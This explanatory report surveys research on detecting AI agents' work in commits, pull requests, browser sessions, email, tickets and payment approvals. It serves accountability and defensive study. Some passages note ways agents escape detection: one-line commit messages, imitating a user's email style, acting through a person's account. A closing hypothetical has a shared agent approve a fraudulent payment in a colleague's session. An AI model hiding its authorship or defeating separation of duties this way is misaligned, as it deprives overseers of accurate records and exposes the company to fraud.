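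The 334 "human" requests that disclosed an agent can be used to check AgenTag, because Ghaleb removed the disclosures before AgenTag scored the requests. Of the 87 human requests that AgenTag rated more than 90% likely to be an agent's, 39.1% had contained a disclosure, compared with 5.0% of all human requests. AgenTag was evidently detecting real features of how agents write. Ghaleb also read the 40 highest-scoring requests and found that 14 disclosed an agent, another 16 had the kind of structured description typical of agents, and 10 were inconclusive. Some of the high-scoring requests without a disclosure may also be agents' work, but the data cannot confirm this.

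Reviewers can learn to spot each agent's habits. Copilot began 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan." Claude Code's commit messages had a summary line followed by a detailed list, with a median length of 231 characters excluding the trailer.

Deleting the marks makes some agents much harder to identify but barely affects others. In the test of naming the agent from its text, deleting them lowered the F1 score from 0.717 to 0.446 for Claude Code, but only from 0.992 to 0.983 for Codex. Claude Code's requests in AIDev were originally identified by their trailers, so its 0.717 score is partly circular. An agent's owner could also tell it to write in a plain, human style, for instance in the project's instruction file. Ghaleb expects this to reduce accuracy but did not test it.

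### Millions of commits without their marks

Maintainers rarely receive equal numbers of agent and human contributions. *Agent or Human?* tested detectors with agent work in its actual proportion, and on single commits instead of whole pull requests. The researchers collected 7,837,946 commits made in 1,226 established repositories during three 15-month periods. The first period was before language-model assistants, and the last, from June 2025 to August 2026, was after coding agents had become widely available.

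Researchers identified agent commits by author account or, for Claude Code, by the trailer in its commit messages. Claude Code made 141,034 commits, Copilot made 27,179, and Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules together made 1,548. The counts exclude Codex because neither method identifies its commits. The researchers then deleted lines that credited an agent and replaced other mentions of the tools with a placeholder.

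The main test used 2,704,768 commits from the last period, 5.9% of them made by agents. The detectors never trained on the repositories they were tested on. XGBoost used 32 measurements of each commit, such as message length and the number of changed files. TF-IDF, an older method, counts words and gives more weight to those that are rare elsewhere. A simple statistical model then learns which words suggest an agent made the commit.

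| Detector | What it examined | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 32 measurements | 0.792 | 18.4% | 47.3% |
| TF-IDF | Message and code | 0.859 | 33.2% | 49.7% |
| TF-IDF | Message only | 0.859 | 32.0% | 53.4% |
| TF-IDF | Code only | 0.716 | 14.6% | 38.8% |

The best detector had a ROC AUC of 0.859, but only a third of the commits it flagged were by agents. At a threshold the researchers had chosen on other data, it flagged about 80,000 agent commits and about 160,000 commits labeled human, and missed another 80,000 agent commits.

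Even with a threshold high enough to flag only the 1% of commits that XGBoost scored highest, just 31.6% of the flagged commits were by agents, and these made up 5.3% of all agent commits.

More advanced models didn't solve the problem either. On a smaller sample, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, given 16 examples but no special training, reached an ROC AUC of 0.802, about the same as XGBoost. CodeBERT, a neural network trained on code, reached 0.852 using only commit messages. At the real share of agent commits, GPT-6 Sol's precision would have been 14% and CodeBERT's 17%.

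The true precision could be somewhat higher than these figures, because some of the 160,000 apparent mistakes may be agent commits whose owners turned the marks off. AgenTag's high-scoring human requests suggest such cases exist. The researchers plan to inspect high-scoring human commits by hand but haven't yet, and they say the direction of the resulting error is unknown.

Commits whose marks a researcher deleted differ from commits that never had a mark. Developers who turn attribution off may also edit the agent's messages or ask for shorter ones, so the test can't show how well the detectors would find their commits.

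### What the detectors respond to

Most of the signal comes from the length of the commit message. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human one had 10. Withholding all measurements of the message lowered XGBoost's ROC AUC from 0.792 to 0.645, while withholding any other group of measurements made almost no difference. A detector that used only the number of words in the message, lines changed and files changed reached 0.789, nearly as high as with all 32 measurements.

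The researchers compared agent and human commits of similar size from the same repository, programming language and month to find out what else the detectors had learned. For Claude Code, XGBoost's ROC AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.543, barely better than guessing, and TF-IDF's fell from 0.860 to 0.600. Copilot remained somewhat easier to detect, at 0.692 with XGBoost and 0.737 with TF-IDF.

An employee could therefore probably hide Claude Code's commits from these detectors by telling it to write one-line messages, while a conscientious programmer who explains every change at length is likely to be flagged repeatedly. The problem may grow because people's commit messages are getting longer. XGBoost did better, at 0.841, when the human commits came from 2023 and 2024 than when they came from the same period as the agents' commits.

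The code itself provided little evidence of agent authorship. CodeBERT scored only 0.589 on code without the commit message. Among commits of similar size, TF-IDF on code alone scored 0.533 for Claude Code and 0.545 for Copilot. Ghaleb found the same pattern in pull requests, using four ways of representing code. In earlier research on telling human programmers apart, by contrast, code style was the best clue.

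Masking a tool's name can leave other identifying marks in a commit. After the researchers masked the name, 85.2% of the sampled Copilot commits still had a co-author trailer, compared with 6.0% of human ones. Many of the Copilot trailers are probably there because GitHub credits the person who assigned the task. When the researchers left these trailers and the "Initial plan" lines in, TF-IDF's score for Copilot among commits of similar size rose from 0.737 to 0.907. If a test doesn't remove such lines, a detector will seem much better at recognizing style than it is.

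### New agents and later months

A detector in real use will encounter agents that didn't exist when it was trained. To simulate this, *Agent or Human?* removed one agent at a time from the training data, together with every repository where it appeared.

| Agent missing from training | XGBoost ROC AUC | TF-IDF ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.702 | 0.524 |
| Copilot | 0.706 | 0.630 |
| Cursor | 0.898 | 0.739 |
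| Devin | 0.893 | 0.889 |
| Google Jules | 0.921 | 0.835 |

TF-IDF, the best detector of known agents, did little better than chance on Claude Code when Claude Code was left out of its training data, because the words it had learned were specific to other agents. XGBoost did better because it relied mainly on message length. The high scores for the last three agents come from few commits, and those detectors had trained mostly on Claude Code, which, like those agents, writes long messages.

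The thresholds transferred to new agents even less well than the rankings did. With a threshold chosen using data from other agents, XGBoost found only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits, or roughly 700 of 141,034. A company using this detector could conclude that it had almost no agent commits when it had thousands.

AgenTag is designed to flag requests that don't resemble those of any agent in its training data. When Ghaleb left one of the five agents out of training, the system separated that agent's requests from those of the other four with an average ROC AUC of 0.837. It could then add the new agent from ten labeled examples without retraining. This test again contained only agents' requests, so it doesn't show whether AgenTag would mistake an unusual human writer for a new agent.

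A detector's performance also changes over time, though not always for the worse. *Agent or Human?* trained XGBoost on commits from June 2025 and tested it on each later month. For Copilot, its ROC AUC fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August without any retraining. Copilot's messages changed during this period. The share with an "Initial plan" line fell from 26.3% in February to 8.8% in April, and later rose again.

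For Claude Code, the decline was clearer with TF-IDF, whose score fell from 0.733 to 0.631 over 13 months. Training it on data through July 2026 raised its score for August to 0.801. Retraining XGBoost brought a smaller gain for Claude Code and no clear gain for Copilot, so a company can't assume that retraining on newer data will restore a detector's performance.

Precision can rise with the base rate even when a detector isn't improving. XGBoost's precision for Claude Code rose from 2.8% to 32.0% over the same months, while Claude Code's share of the tested commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%. Yet with the original threshold, the detector found at most 9.1% of Claude Code's commits in any month.

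### Why the results agree

An F1 score of 97.2% and a precision of 33.2% are results for different questions about detecting agents' code, so they do not conflict.

| | Ghaleb, January | Ghaleb, August | *Agent or Human?*, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which of five agents wrote this? | Did an agent or a person write this? | Did an agent or a person write this? |
| Unit | Pull request | Pull request | Single commit |
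| Agents' share of the test | 100% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Marks | Left in | Removed | Removed |
| Main result | F1 of 97.2% | F1 of 0.89 | Precision of 33.2% at best |

The January study's data included no human work, so the study could not measure how often human work would be mistaken for an agent's. AgenTag was tested on both, but only half of its test cases were human. If its errors fell equally on agents and people, an F1 score of 0.89 would correspond to a precision of about 34% where agents wrote 5.9% of the contributions. That is almost the same as the best result for commits.

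On a sample with equal numbers of agent and human commits, the October study's best detector reached a weighted F1 score of 0.780. This is more directly comparable to AgenTag's score of 0.769, which was also on a balanced sample but used only commit messages. On the full set of commits, where people wrote 94%, TF-IDF's weighted F1 score rose to 0.919 even though two-thirds of its flags were wrong. The score was high because it mostly reflected how well TF-IDF recognized human commits.

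AgenTag also had more information available, because a pull request has a title, a description and often several commits, while a single commit may have a message of only a few words. Maintainers should examine the whole request when they can.

If Alice has said that an agent wrote a change but can't remember which agent, a classifier like the one from January could suggest one. The detectors from August and October are better suited to helping a security team decide what to read first.

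For projects that need to know which commits agents wrote, *Agent or Human?* recommends requiring a disclosure trailer and checking for it automatically before accepting a change. The check could require every contributor to name an agent or state that none was involved. It would catch people who forgot or whose tool had a different default, but not someone willing to lie.

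## Recognizing agents in browser sessions

Much office work never passes through a code repository. Employees file expenses, update customer records and approve orders in web applications, and an agent can do the same work through their browser. Suppose Alice logs in to her company's finance service, passes the second login check and asks a browser agent to file her claims. The access log might contain this:

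```text
10:02:17  POST /claims  user=alice@example.com  ip=203.0.113.24  browser=Chrome
```

The line would be identical if Alice had filled in the form herself. Her browser attaches the session cookie, a small token that keeps her logged in, to every request it sends. The request comes from her usual network address and names her usual browser, because the agent is using that browser. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) notes that many agents use Chromium, the open-source program behind Chrome, so even an agent with its own browser may send a generic browser name. An agent that runs in the cloud is easier to notice, because it connects from its maker's servers.

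### What a web application can observe

The finance service receives more information than it usually logs. Each request includes headers, which are short lines of text that list the browser's name and version, its preferred languages and the types of content it can accept. A script in the page can also read properties such as the screen size, installed fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. Together, these properties form a browser fingerprint.

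The script can record input too. The browser reports an event whenever the mouse moves, a key goes down or comes up, or the page scrolls. Typing a word normally produces a series of key events, while pasting it produces a single paste event. A program can also set a field's contents directly, which may produce only a "change" event. Comparing the events' timestamps shows how long each key stayed down and how long the user paused between actions.

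A company can add such a script to an application it built, but it depends on the supplier to add one to an application it bought. The script records Alice as well as her agent, so it raises the same privacy questions as any keystroke monitoring.

### Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. They ran seven agents 1,000 times each and collected 546 sessions from 56 students. The agents differed most visibly in how they entered text.

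| Agent | How text entered a field | Average time between keys |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasted with Ctrl+V | Not applicable |
| Atlas (OpenAI's browser) | Pasted by the program, without a keyboard shortcut | Not applicable |
| Comet | Pasted by the program | Not applicable |
| Claude for Chrome | Filled directly; typed only when told to | Under 1 ms |
| Manus | Typed | 1.4 ms |
| Browser Use | Typed | 5.3 ms |
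| Skyvern | Typed the last 20 characters and filled the rest directly | 9.5 ms |

A person typing 40 words a minute takes about 300 milliseconds per character. The students' keystroke timing varied much more than any agent's, and they often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. Corrections were less useful as evidence because Skyvern repeatedly typed an answer, deleted it and typed another, so it used the delete key about as often as people did.

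Every agent's pointer jumped to its target just before each click, whereas the students' pointers moved in a stream of small steps. The agents also scrolled in jumps, either straight to the target item or in short bursts. The students generally scrolled for longer and less regularly, although ChatGPT Agent scrolled farther on average than the students did.

Wang and colleagues trained an XGBoost classifier to tell whether a person or an agent was using the browser and, if it was an agent, which one. The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.82 with browser fingerprints alone and 0.999 with behavior alone, and it made no mistakes with both. Fingerprints were weaker because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had the same fingerprint when they ran on the same computer. An agent in the browser on Alice's laptop would normally share her fingerprint too. This overlap between person and agent never occurred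 in the study because the students used their own computers, but Wang and colleagues warn that it could occur in practice.

Behavior was also less reliable on tasks missing from the training data, where the classifier's F1 score using behavior alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding fingerprints raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97, but fingerprints would probably help much less if the person and the agent shared a computer. These scores reflect confusion between different agents as well as between agents and people, so they don't show how often the classifier would have mistaken a student for an agent.

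The perfect score does not rule out many false alarms. The test data included only about 109 human sessions, and making no errors on them is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 2.7%. If agents ran 1% of the finance service's sessions, that rate would produce almost three false alarms for every agent found. The uncertainty is even greater because each student contributed several sessions.

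The classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance when it used both behavior and fingerprints, and about three minutes when it used behavior alone. Most of the agents had finished their task within those three minutes.

### Headers and network connections

An agent that brings its own browser may leave evidence before it interacts with the page. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents 30 times each and compared them with 30 people and three web crawlers (programs that download pages by following links).

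The agents' headers often looked wrong. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT identified their browser as headless Chrome, a version that runs without a visible window, and left out the preferred language. AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, gave contradictory browser details in 93% of its requests. Browser Use usually identified itself as headless Chrome too. It included a preferred language, but 89% of its requests combined headers in ways that a real browser wouldn't, such as marking a request for an embedded image as not caused by any page. A browser normally requests such an image on behalf of the page that contains it. Skyvern's headers looked almost like those of a human user's browser.

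Kang and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each kind of evidence:

| Evidence | Overall accuracy | F1 score for people |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | 85.7% | 0.54 |
| Setup of the encrypted connection | 76.7% | 0.97 |
| Headers | 82.0% | 0.95 |
| Behavior on the page | 100% | 1.00 |

The high scores for people in the middle two rows could come from the classifier learning to recognize the laptop they used. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers had them all use a laptop belonging to the research team. Removing the features most closely tied to a particular machine or browser lowered the F1 score for people to 0.84 for the connection and 0.94 for headers.

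The perfect score for behavior may partly reflect the test's design. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page in all 30 runs, while the people were told to complete every page. Since the features included which pages a visitor had opened, the classifier could have separated these agents from people by the missing page alone.

Kang and colleagues also report that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT moved the mouse between clicks, which seems to contradict Wang and colleagues. Both results may be right, because Kang and colleagues measured the total distance the pointer traveled, and a sudden jump adds as much distance as a gradual movement. The two studies also tested different versions of the agents.

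The headers probably wouldn't help the service detect Alice's agent, because the agent works in her ordinary browser, which sends its usual headers. The service would have to rely on what happens on the page.

### Recognizing the automation software

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) found that their detector didn't need the four features they had designed to capture an agent's rhythm. The rhythm they looked for was a pause while the model reads the page, followed by a burst of actions.

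The researchers recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a popular library for operating a browser from code. The tasks included filling in forms, reading Wikipedia and logging in to a website. The human sessions came from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep bots out. For ordinary bots, the researchers generated artificial data from descriptions in earlier work.

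Two neural networks trained only on people and bots often mistook agents for people, one in 39.1% of the agent sessions and the other in 34.5%. XGBoost, trained on the same two categories, made no such mistakes. When the researchers added agents as a third category, none of the three types of detector missed an agent in any of 30 runs.

To find out how little information was enough, Choudhary and colleagues trained 9,401 classifiers, each on one to five of 17 behavioral features, plus some basic facts about the browser. Two features were enough to find every agent:

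- the number of mouse-movement events per second
- the share of clicks that came just after a sudden jump of the pointer

With this pair, 99.4% of the sessions flagged as agents were in fact agents. Replacing the second feature with the variation in click duration raised this to 100%. Using one feature alone also detected every agent, but only by flagging every session, so its precision was 33%.

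The agents scored zero on pointer jumps because Playwright's clicks often arrived with no recorded movement beforehand, leaving no jump to count. The agents' clicks also varied very little in duration. Both signs come from the way Playwright operates the browser, so they would appear whichever model chose the actions.

The detector was therefore recognizing Playwright, and it could fail on agents that use other software. Some agents control the whole computer, not just the browser, and their clicks reach the page through the operating system, as a person's do. Choudhary and colleagues expect their detector to miss these agents. They expect it to work on other tools that use Chrome's built-in remote-control interface, but they tested only Playwright. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) comes with scripts and data for several automation tools, including Selenium, Puppeteer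 and Playwright, which could help others compare them. Agents can also weaken such signals by deliberately imitating people, although Choudhary and colleagues' detector still found every agent when they tested this.

A detector is also likely to mistake an ordinary script for an agent. Many companies test their own websites with fixed Playwright scripts that use no language model. Behavior alone can't distinguish such a script from an agent if both operate the browser in the same way. The study used artificial data for its bots, so its results don't show whether the detector could separate an agent from a real Playwright script.

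In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) did include real scripts, recording 720 visits to a test shop by 12 people, six kinds of bot and three kinds of agent. Some of the bots used the same browser tools as the agents. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on tasks they hadn't seen. They recognized all 24 human visits in the test, and their only mistakes were confusing bots and agents. Two classifiers mistook 46 and 47 of the 360 bot visits for agent visits, while a third made no mistakes.

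In that test, the median gap between requests was 3.2 seconds for an agent and 0.4 seconds for a bot. The model's thinking time may therefore help to tell an agent from a script, even if it isn't needed to tell an agent from a person. Xu and Li don't consider these gaps reliable, because a program can easily change them. The test was also small, and only four people made the 24 human visits.

A detector will probably also mistake some people who rarely use a mouse for agents. Solving the CAPTCHAs in Choudhary and colleagues' data took constant mouse movement, so the human sessions had many movement events. To check whether the task had biased the results, the researchers removed the features that depended on typing and scrolling, and the detector still found every agent. But they kept the rate of mouse movement, which also depends on the task. An employee who reads a long page, moves between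 fields with the Tab key or uses a screen reader may produce very few mouse events, and a password manager can fill a field without a keystroke.

These studies also did not test sessions that a person and an agent shared. For example, a user might find a form herself, let the agent fill it in, and then press "submit". A detector that assigns one label to the whole session could miss the agent or attribute the user's own actions to it.

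### Naming the model behind an agent

The model behind an agent affects its behavior in ways that a website can measure. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which model was behind each session, already knowing that the sessions were agents'. They had 14 models answer questions using Wikipedia and choose products on Amazon, all through the same harness, Midscene.js. A script in the page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and page changes.

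XGBoost's average F1 score across the models was between 0.73 and 0.79, depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The most useful clues were mostly about timing, such as how long the agent waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied. The classifier needed a fairly long session, as its average score rose from 0.27 after 10 recorded events to 0.72 after 100.

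Classifiers worked poorly on harnesses and websites they hadn't been trained on. The researchers also ran six of the models through Browser Use, and a classifier trained on one harness did about as well as guessing on the other. Training on both brought the F1 score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. A classifier trained on Wikipedia scored 0.30 on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon scored 0.26 on Wikipedia.

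To use this method, the finance service would need labeled sessions from its own pages for each combination of harness and model it expected to see. It would also need another way to rule out human users, because the study had no human sessions. Even correctly identifying the model would be of limited use in an investigation, since thousands of agents may run on the same one. Lugoloobi and colleagues are mainly worried about hostile websites, which could identify a visiting model and choose an attack known to work on it.

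### Signed web requests

If agents identified themselves, a website wouldn't need to guess. Any program can put a false name in a header, so the name needs a cryptographic signature that the website can check. Web Bot Auth provides this using an existing standard for signing web requests. Meunier (2025) announced two early drafts in May 2025. In August 2026, an IETF working group adopted a later version by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google.

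The current draft, IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), works roughly like this:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its website.
2. The agent signs part of each request with the private key. A header called "Signature-Agent" tells the receiving site where to find the directory.
3. The site downloads the public key and checks the signature.

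A separate IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which operators can state who they are, what their agent is for and how many requests to expect from it.

If Alice's browser agent signed its requests, the finance service could log both her account and the agent's operator. That would be much better than the log line at the start of this section. But the operator may be a software company that uses the same key for millions of customers. In that case, the signature wouldn't identify the particular agent, though an identity issued by Alice's own company could.

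A valid signature doesn't prove that a language model took part. Xu and Li point out that an ordinary script can use an agent's credentials, just as a bot can log in with a person's password.

### Proof-of-Agentness

Xu and Li propose a test called Proof-of-Agentness, which reverses the purpose of a CAPTCHA. A growing number of online services are meant for agents, and simple scripts could flood them with junk. To keep these scripts out, a service would ask each visitor for evidence that a language model is interpreting information, choosing actions or writing responses.

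In their version, the service sends a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words with a question about it. One example is a laboratory report with measurements for six substances scattered among irrelevant numbers and corrections. The question is which of two receptors had the higher value on one measure. The service generates the report from a private template, so it already has the answer and can check a reply almost instantly.

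Eight language models answered 772 of 800 questions correctly, or 96.5%. The weakest model scored 85% and the best two scored 100%. A simple script that matched keywords scored 21%, and another that looked for fixed sentence patterns scored 4%. The models used an average of 1,647 tokens per answer, and their median response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds.

A success rate of 21% would be too high if a script could keep trying, because it would pass at least once in ten independent attempts about 91% of the time. Requiring three correct answers in a row would cut the script's chance of passing to about 1%, but a model with the average score would then fail about one time in ten. An attacker who learned the templates could also write a much better script, so Xu and Li recommend replacing the templates regularly.

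Passing the test shows only that something understood the report. A patient person could pass it, and so could a script that sends the question to a language model and does everything else itself. More frequent tests would force such a script to call the model more often, but would also slow down honest agents.

Proof-of-Agentness is therefore a poor way to find undisclosed agents. Alice's agent has no reason to take the test when it can use the page meant for her. The method is better suited to a service meant only for agents.

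### Which agents have a reason to comply

An agent's operator has a reason to sign requests if websites treat identified agents better than unidentified ones. A shopping agent might get past checks that stop other bots, and a supplier's agent might need a customer's permission to connect at all. Legal duties to disclose could give operators another reason to sign, and a company can refuse to buy agents that don't. The operator of a spam bot gains nothing by signing, and an employee who is hiding an agent will probably choose one that doesn't sign.

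At present, an agent can be worse off for identifying itself. Wang and colleagues turned on the free tools for blocking AI bots from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. Only Manus was fully blocked, probably because it identifies itself, and the other six agents completed their tasks. They list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern as agents that don't take part in Web Bot Auth. Agents that do take part can choose which requests to sign.

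A missing signature is very weak evidence of an agent, because people's browsers don't sign requests this way. Alice's own requests to the finance service would also be unsigned. On an interface meant only for software, by contrast, a company can reject every request that doesn't name a registered agent. An invalid signature is more informative than a missing one, because it suggests either a technical fault or someone using the operator's name without its key. The finance service could require signatures at a separate entry point for agents, but it would still have to accept unsigned requests on the pages employees use.

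## Checking email, ticketing and finance systems

Someone who receives an email can check only its text and header fields, not the sender's laptop or typing patterns. If an agent sends mail from an employee's mailbox, the "From" line shows the employee's name. Ticketing and finance systems offer more evidence because they keep a history of each change.

### Marking automatic email

Email has had a standard label for automatic messages since *Automatic E-Mail Responses* (Moore, 2004) defined the "Auto-Submitted" header field. Its value is "auto-generated" for mail that a program sends unprompted, such as a nightly report, and "auto-replied" for a program's direct response to another message. The value "no" marks a message from a human. One aim was to stop programs from answering each other endlessly, so a vacation responder that follows the standard ignores any message with the field.

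If an email's Auto-Submitted header has a value other than "no", recipients may assume that no human submitted the message. They can't tell from the header whether an agent or a fixed script sent it, because both use the same values. The header also describes only how a message was sent, so if an agent drafts a reply and Alice presses "send", her mail program should leave the header out.

Moore reserved values beginning with "x-" for private use among parties that agree on them. A company could therefore label its agents' internal mail "x-agent" without waiting for a new standard.

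### The proposed agent fields

Chuang and Gustafsson (2026), in *Agent Attribution Header Fields*, propose two fields, either of which would declare that an agent sent the message and identify the person responsible for the agent. "Agent-of" contains that person's email address, or several addresses if people share responsibility. "Agent-attribution" contains structured data, encoded as letters and digits, for more complicated chains of responsibility. When one agent creates another, the new agent should also receive the responsible person's details.

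If Alice's invoice agent answered a supplier without her involvement, the header might look like this:

```text
From: Alice <alice@example.com>
To: billing@supplier.example
Subject: Re: Invoice 2231
Date: Fri, 4 Dec 2026 09:20:11 +0000
Auto-Submitted: auto-replied
Agent-of: alice@example.com
Agent-attribution: eyJyZXNwb25zaWJsZSI6WyJhbGljZUBleGFtcGxlLmNvbSJdfQ==
DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; d=example.com; s=mail;
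    h=from:to:subject:date:auto-submitted:agent-of:agent-attribution;
    bh=<hash of the message body>; b=<signature>
```

The "Agent-attribution" value decodes to `{"responsible":["alice@example.com"]}`. The name "responsible" is invented for this example, because the draft leaves the names to a future registry. The supplier learns that an agent sent the message and that Alice is responsible for it, but not which agent it was. *Structured Email and AI Agents*, an IETF mailing-list thread from August 2025, discussed an earlier idea for a "From-Agent" field that would name the agent.

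The last field is a DKIM signature, which the company's mail server adds. The server uses a private key to sign the fields listed after "h=" and a hash of the body, and the company publishes the matching public key in its domain's DNS records. If anyone changes or removes a signed field in transit, the signature no longer matches. The draft requires recipients who use the agent fields to check that the signature is valid and covers those fields. They must also check that the responsible person's address and the signature belong to the same organization's domain, so a spammer at another domain can't pass off Alice as the owner of their agent.

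The signature belongs to the domain, though, not to Alice. If the server signs whatever its users submit, a colleague could put her address in the field. The field would be safer if the server wrote it, based on the credential the agent used to connect. Chuang and Gustafsson describe the fields as claims by the sender and warn that their presence doesn't make a message trustworthy.

A missing field proves almost nothing, because the sender may never have adopted the fields, the agent may have used Alice's ordinary webmail, or a mail service may have deleted the field. In *Add RFC 3834 Auto-Submitted header to emails by default*, a discussion about the web framework Django, one developer warned that most commercial mail services restrict the fields their customers can use. Some services silently delete fields they don't allow, and others reject the message. If a service deletes a field before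 signing the message, the signature is still valid and the recipient sees no sign of the deletion.

The proposal is far from a standard. The June 19 text is a first version, intended for experimental use and labeled for the Independent Stream, which publishes documents without the IETF's endorsement. No later version seems to have appeared, and the draft expires on December 21, 2026 unless a new version replaces it. *Hardware Attestation for Email Sender Verification* (Drake, 2026) instead proposes that an automated sender prove it has access to a security chip or key. This proves that the hardware is present, but not where the message was composed. The April version of that draft expired on October 31.

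### What the wording of an email reveals

Without a reliable header, a company may turn to software that detects AI-generated text. Hardly any tests of these detectors use current business email. *Beyond checkmate* (2025) notes that recent email collections are scarce and that many contain spam or bulk announcements. Researchers often use messages from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails and missed about 2% of AI-written imitations, although it had not been trained on email. These results are encouraging, but Pangram's maker ran the test itself, using messages written more than twenty years ago.

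Short messages are harder to classify. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, explain why for detectors that score each token (a word or part of one) and average the scores. An average over a few tokens varies more than an average over many, so a threshold chosen on long texts can flag many more short ones. If a threshold has a false-positive rate of α at n₀ tokens, its rate at n tokens is:

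```text
false-positive rate at n = 1 − Φ( z × √(n / n₀) )
```

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value for which Φ(z) = 1 − α. For a false-positive rate of 1% at 200 tokens, z is 2.33. At 50 tokens the square root is 0.5, and the rate rises to 12.2%.

The formula assumes that human writing gets the same average score at every length. This was true of Binoculars, a detector that compares how predictable a text is to two language models. A threshold meant to flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens flagged 29.4% of them at 10 tokens. For a simpler detector, human scores fell as texts got shorter, so the same procedure flagged only 1% of human texts at 10 tokens but missed more AI text.

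Setting a separate threshold for each length kept the average false-positive rate at 5%, but the detectors then missed most AI text. Binoculars did best:

| Length in tokens | AI texts that Binoculars found |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% |
| 50 | 21.6% |
| 100 | 29.3% |
| 200 | 59.1% |

If AI wrote 200 of 1,000 messages, each 50 tokens long, Binoculars would flag about 43 of the AI messages and about 40 of the 800 human ones, so nearly half its flags would be wrong. Error rates also vary with the type of writing. At 50 tokens, one detector using a single threshold flagged 13.2% of human Wikipedia passages but only 0.8% of human news passages. A company would therefore have to set thresholds using its own email, preferably from before its staff had AI tools.

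*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found Binoculars stable across lengths, which is hard to reconcile with these results, though the texts and thresholds may have differed. At 50 words, another detector, RADAR, flagged 61% of human texts at a threshold meant to flag 1%. Fast-DetectGPT kept its false positives at 1%, but the share of AI texts it detected fell from 72% to 32%.

Commercial detectors are better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them on Amazon reviews of about 80 words. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of human reviews, Originality.ai 1.7% and GPTZero 2.4%. These error rates are probably somewhat too low because the researchers chose each threshold on the same texts they tested. For texts under 50 words, they considered only Pangram suitable.

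An agent can also copy its user's style. Epoch AI gave language models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors missed 10% to 18% of these imitations, compared with at most 1% of texts written from a basic prompt. An email agent that can read Alice's sent mail has far more than five samples, and its messages will usually be shorter than the passages in this test, which were about 500 words long.

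Even a perfect text detector can't show whether a person or an agent sent an email. According to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, more than 75% of professionals use AI in their daily work, and writing messages with it has become commonplace. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) notes that people draft and rephrase sensitive business email with both autonomous agents and assistants built into their mail programs. If Alice asks a chatbot to polish a paragraph and then sends it herself, the detector is right to flag the text, but no agent sent it. An agent can also send text written by a person, such as a template Alice wrote years ago. To find out who sent the message, an investigator needs the mail system's record of which application connected and with what credential.

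### Ticket histories

Ticketing systems log the account behind each change, so the evidence depends on which account the agent uses.

An agent's activity is clearest when the agent has its own account. In Jira, a widely used work tracker, each entry in a ticket's change history has an author, whose "accountType" is "app" for an installed application and "atlassian" for an ordinary user. An investigator can filter for applications, but the results will also include every integration that follows fixed rules, so the company still needs its own list of which applications are agents.

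When someone assigns an issue to an agent in Linear, a tracker for software teams, a person can remain the assignee while the agent appears in a separate "delegate" field. This connects the agent to a responsible person, but it shows only who was supposed to do the work. The assignee may have finished the task instead, so an investigator has to check the actor on each later change.

An agent can also post through a user's account. An application that connects to Linear can request "actor=app", which puts its changes under its own name, or "actor=user", which puts them under the name of the person who authorized it. Jira applications can also act as themselves or as a user. Zendesk, a customer-support system, records the channel for each change in its "via" field. The value "api" next to a person's name suggests that a program made the change, although it could be an ordinary script rather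 than an AI agent. Zendesk also calls human support staff "agents", so a search for that role mostly finds people.

| How the agent works | Useful field in the history | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Its own account | Author or actor; "accountType" in Jira | Who requested the change, unless the ticket names them |
| Delegated assignment | "delegate" and assignee in Linear | Whether the agent or the person made a later change, until someone checks its actor |
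| A user's account, through the API | "via" in Zendesk | Whether the program was an agent or a script |
| A user's account, in the browser | None of these | Whether a person or an agent acted |

Ordinary automation can also obscure who made a change in these histories. An administrator can set a Jira automation rule to run as the user who triggered it, and the rule's changes then appear under that user's name.

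There don't seem to be any controlled studies of how often ticket histories credit people with agents' work, so the case for giving agents separate accounts is based on how ticketing products are designed. A company can easily check its own setup by having an agent post one comment through each route and comparing the resulting entries in the ticket history.

### Two approvals from one agent

Finance departments have long guarded against fraud and mistakes through separation of duties, in which one person prepares a payment and another approves it. A thief then needs an accomplice, and a mistake has to get past two people. Payment software usually enforces the rule by checking that the two user accounts differ.

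This check can fail when employees share an agent. Suppose Alice's agent reads a fraudulent invoice and prepares a payment. Her colleague Bob has asked the same agent to clear his approval queue, and it approves the payment in his browser session:

```text
11:02:10  payment 1311 prepared  user=alice@example.com
11:06:45  payment 1311 approved  user=bob@example.com
```

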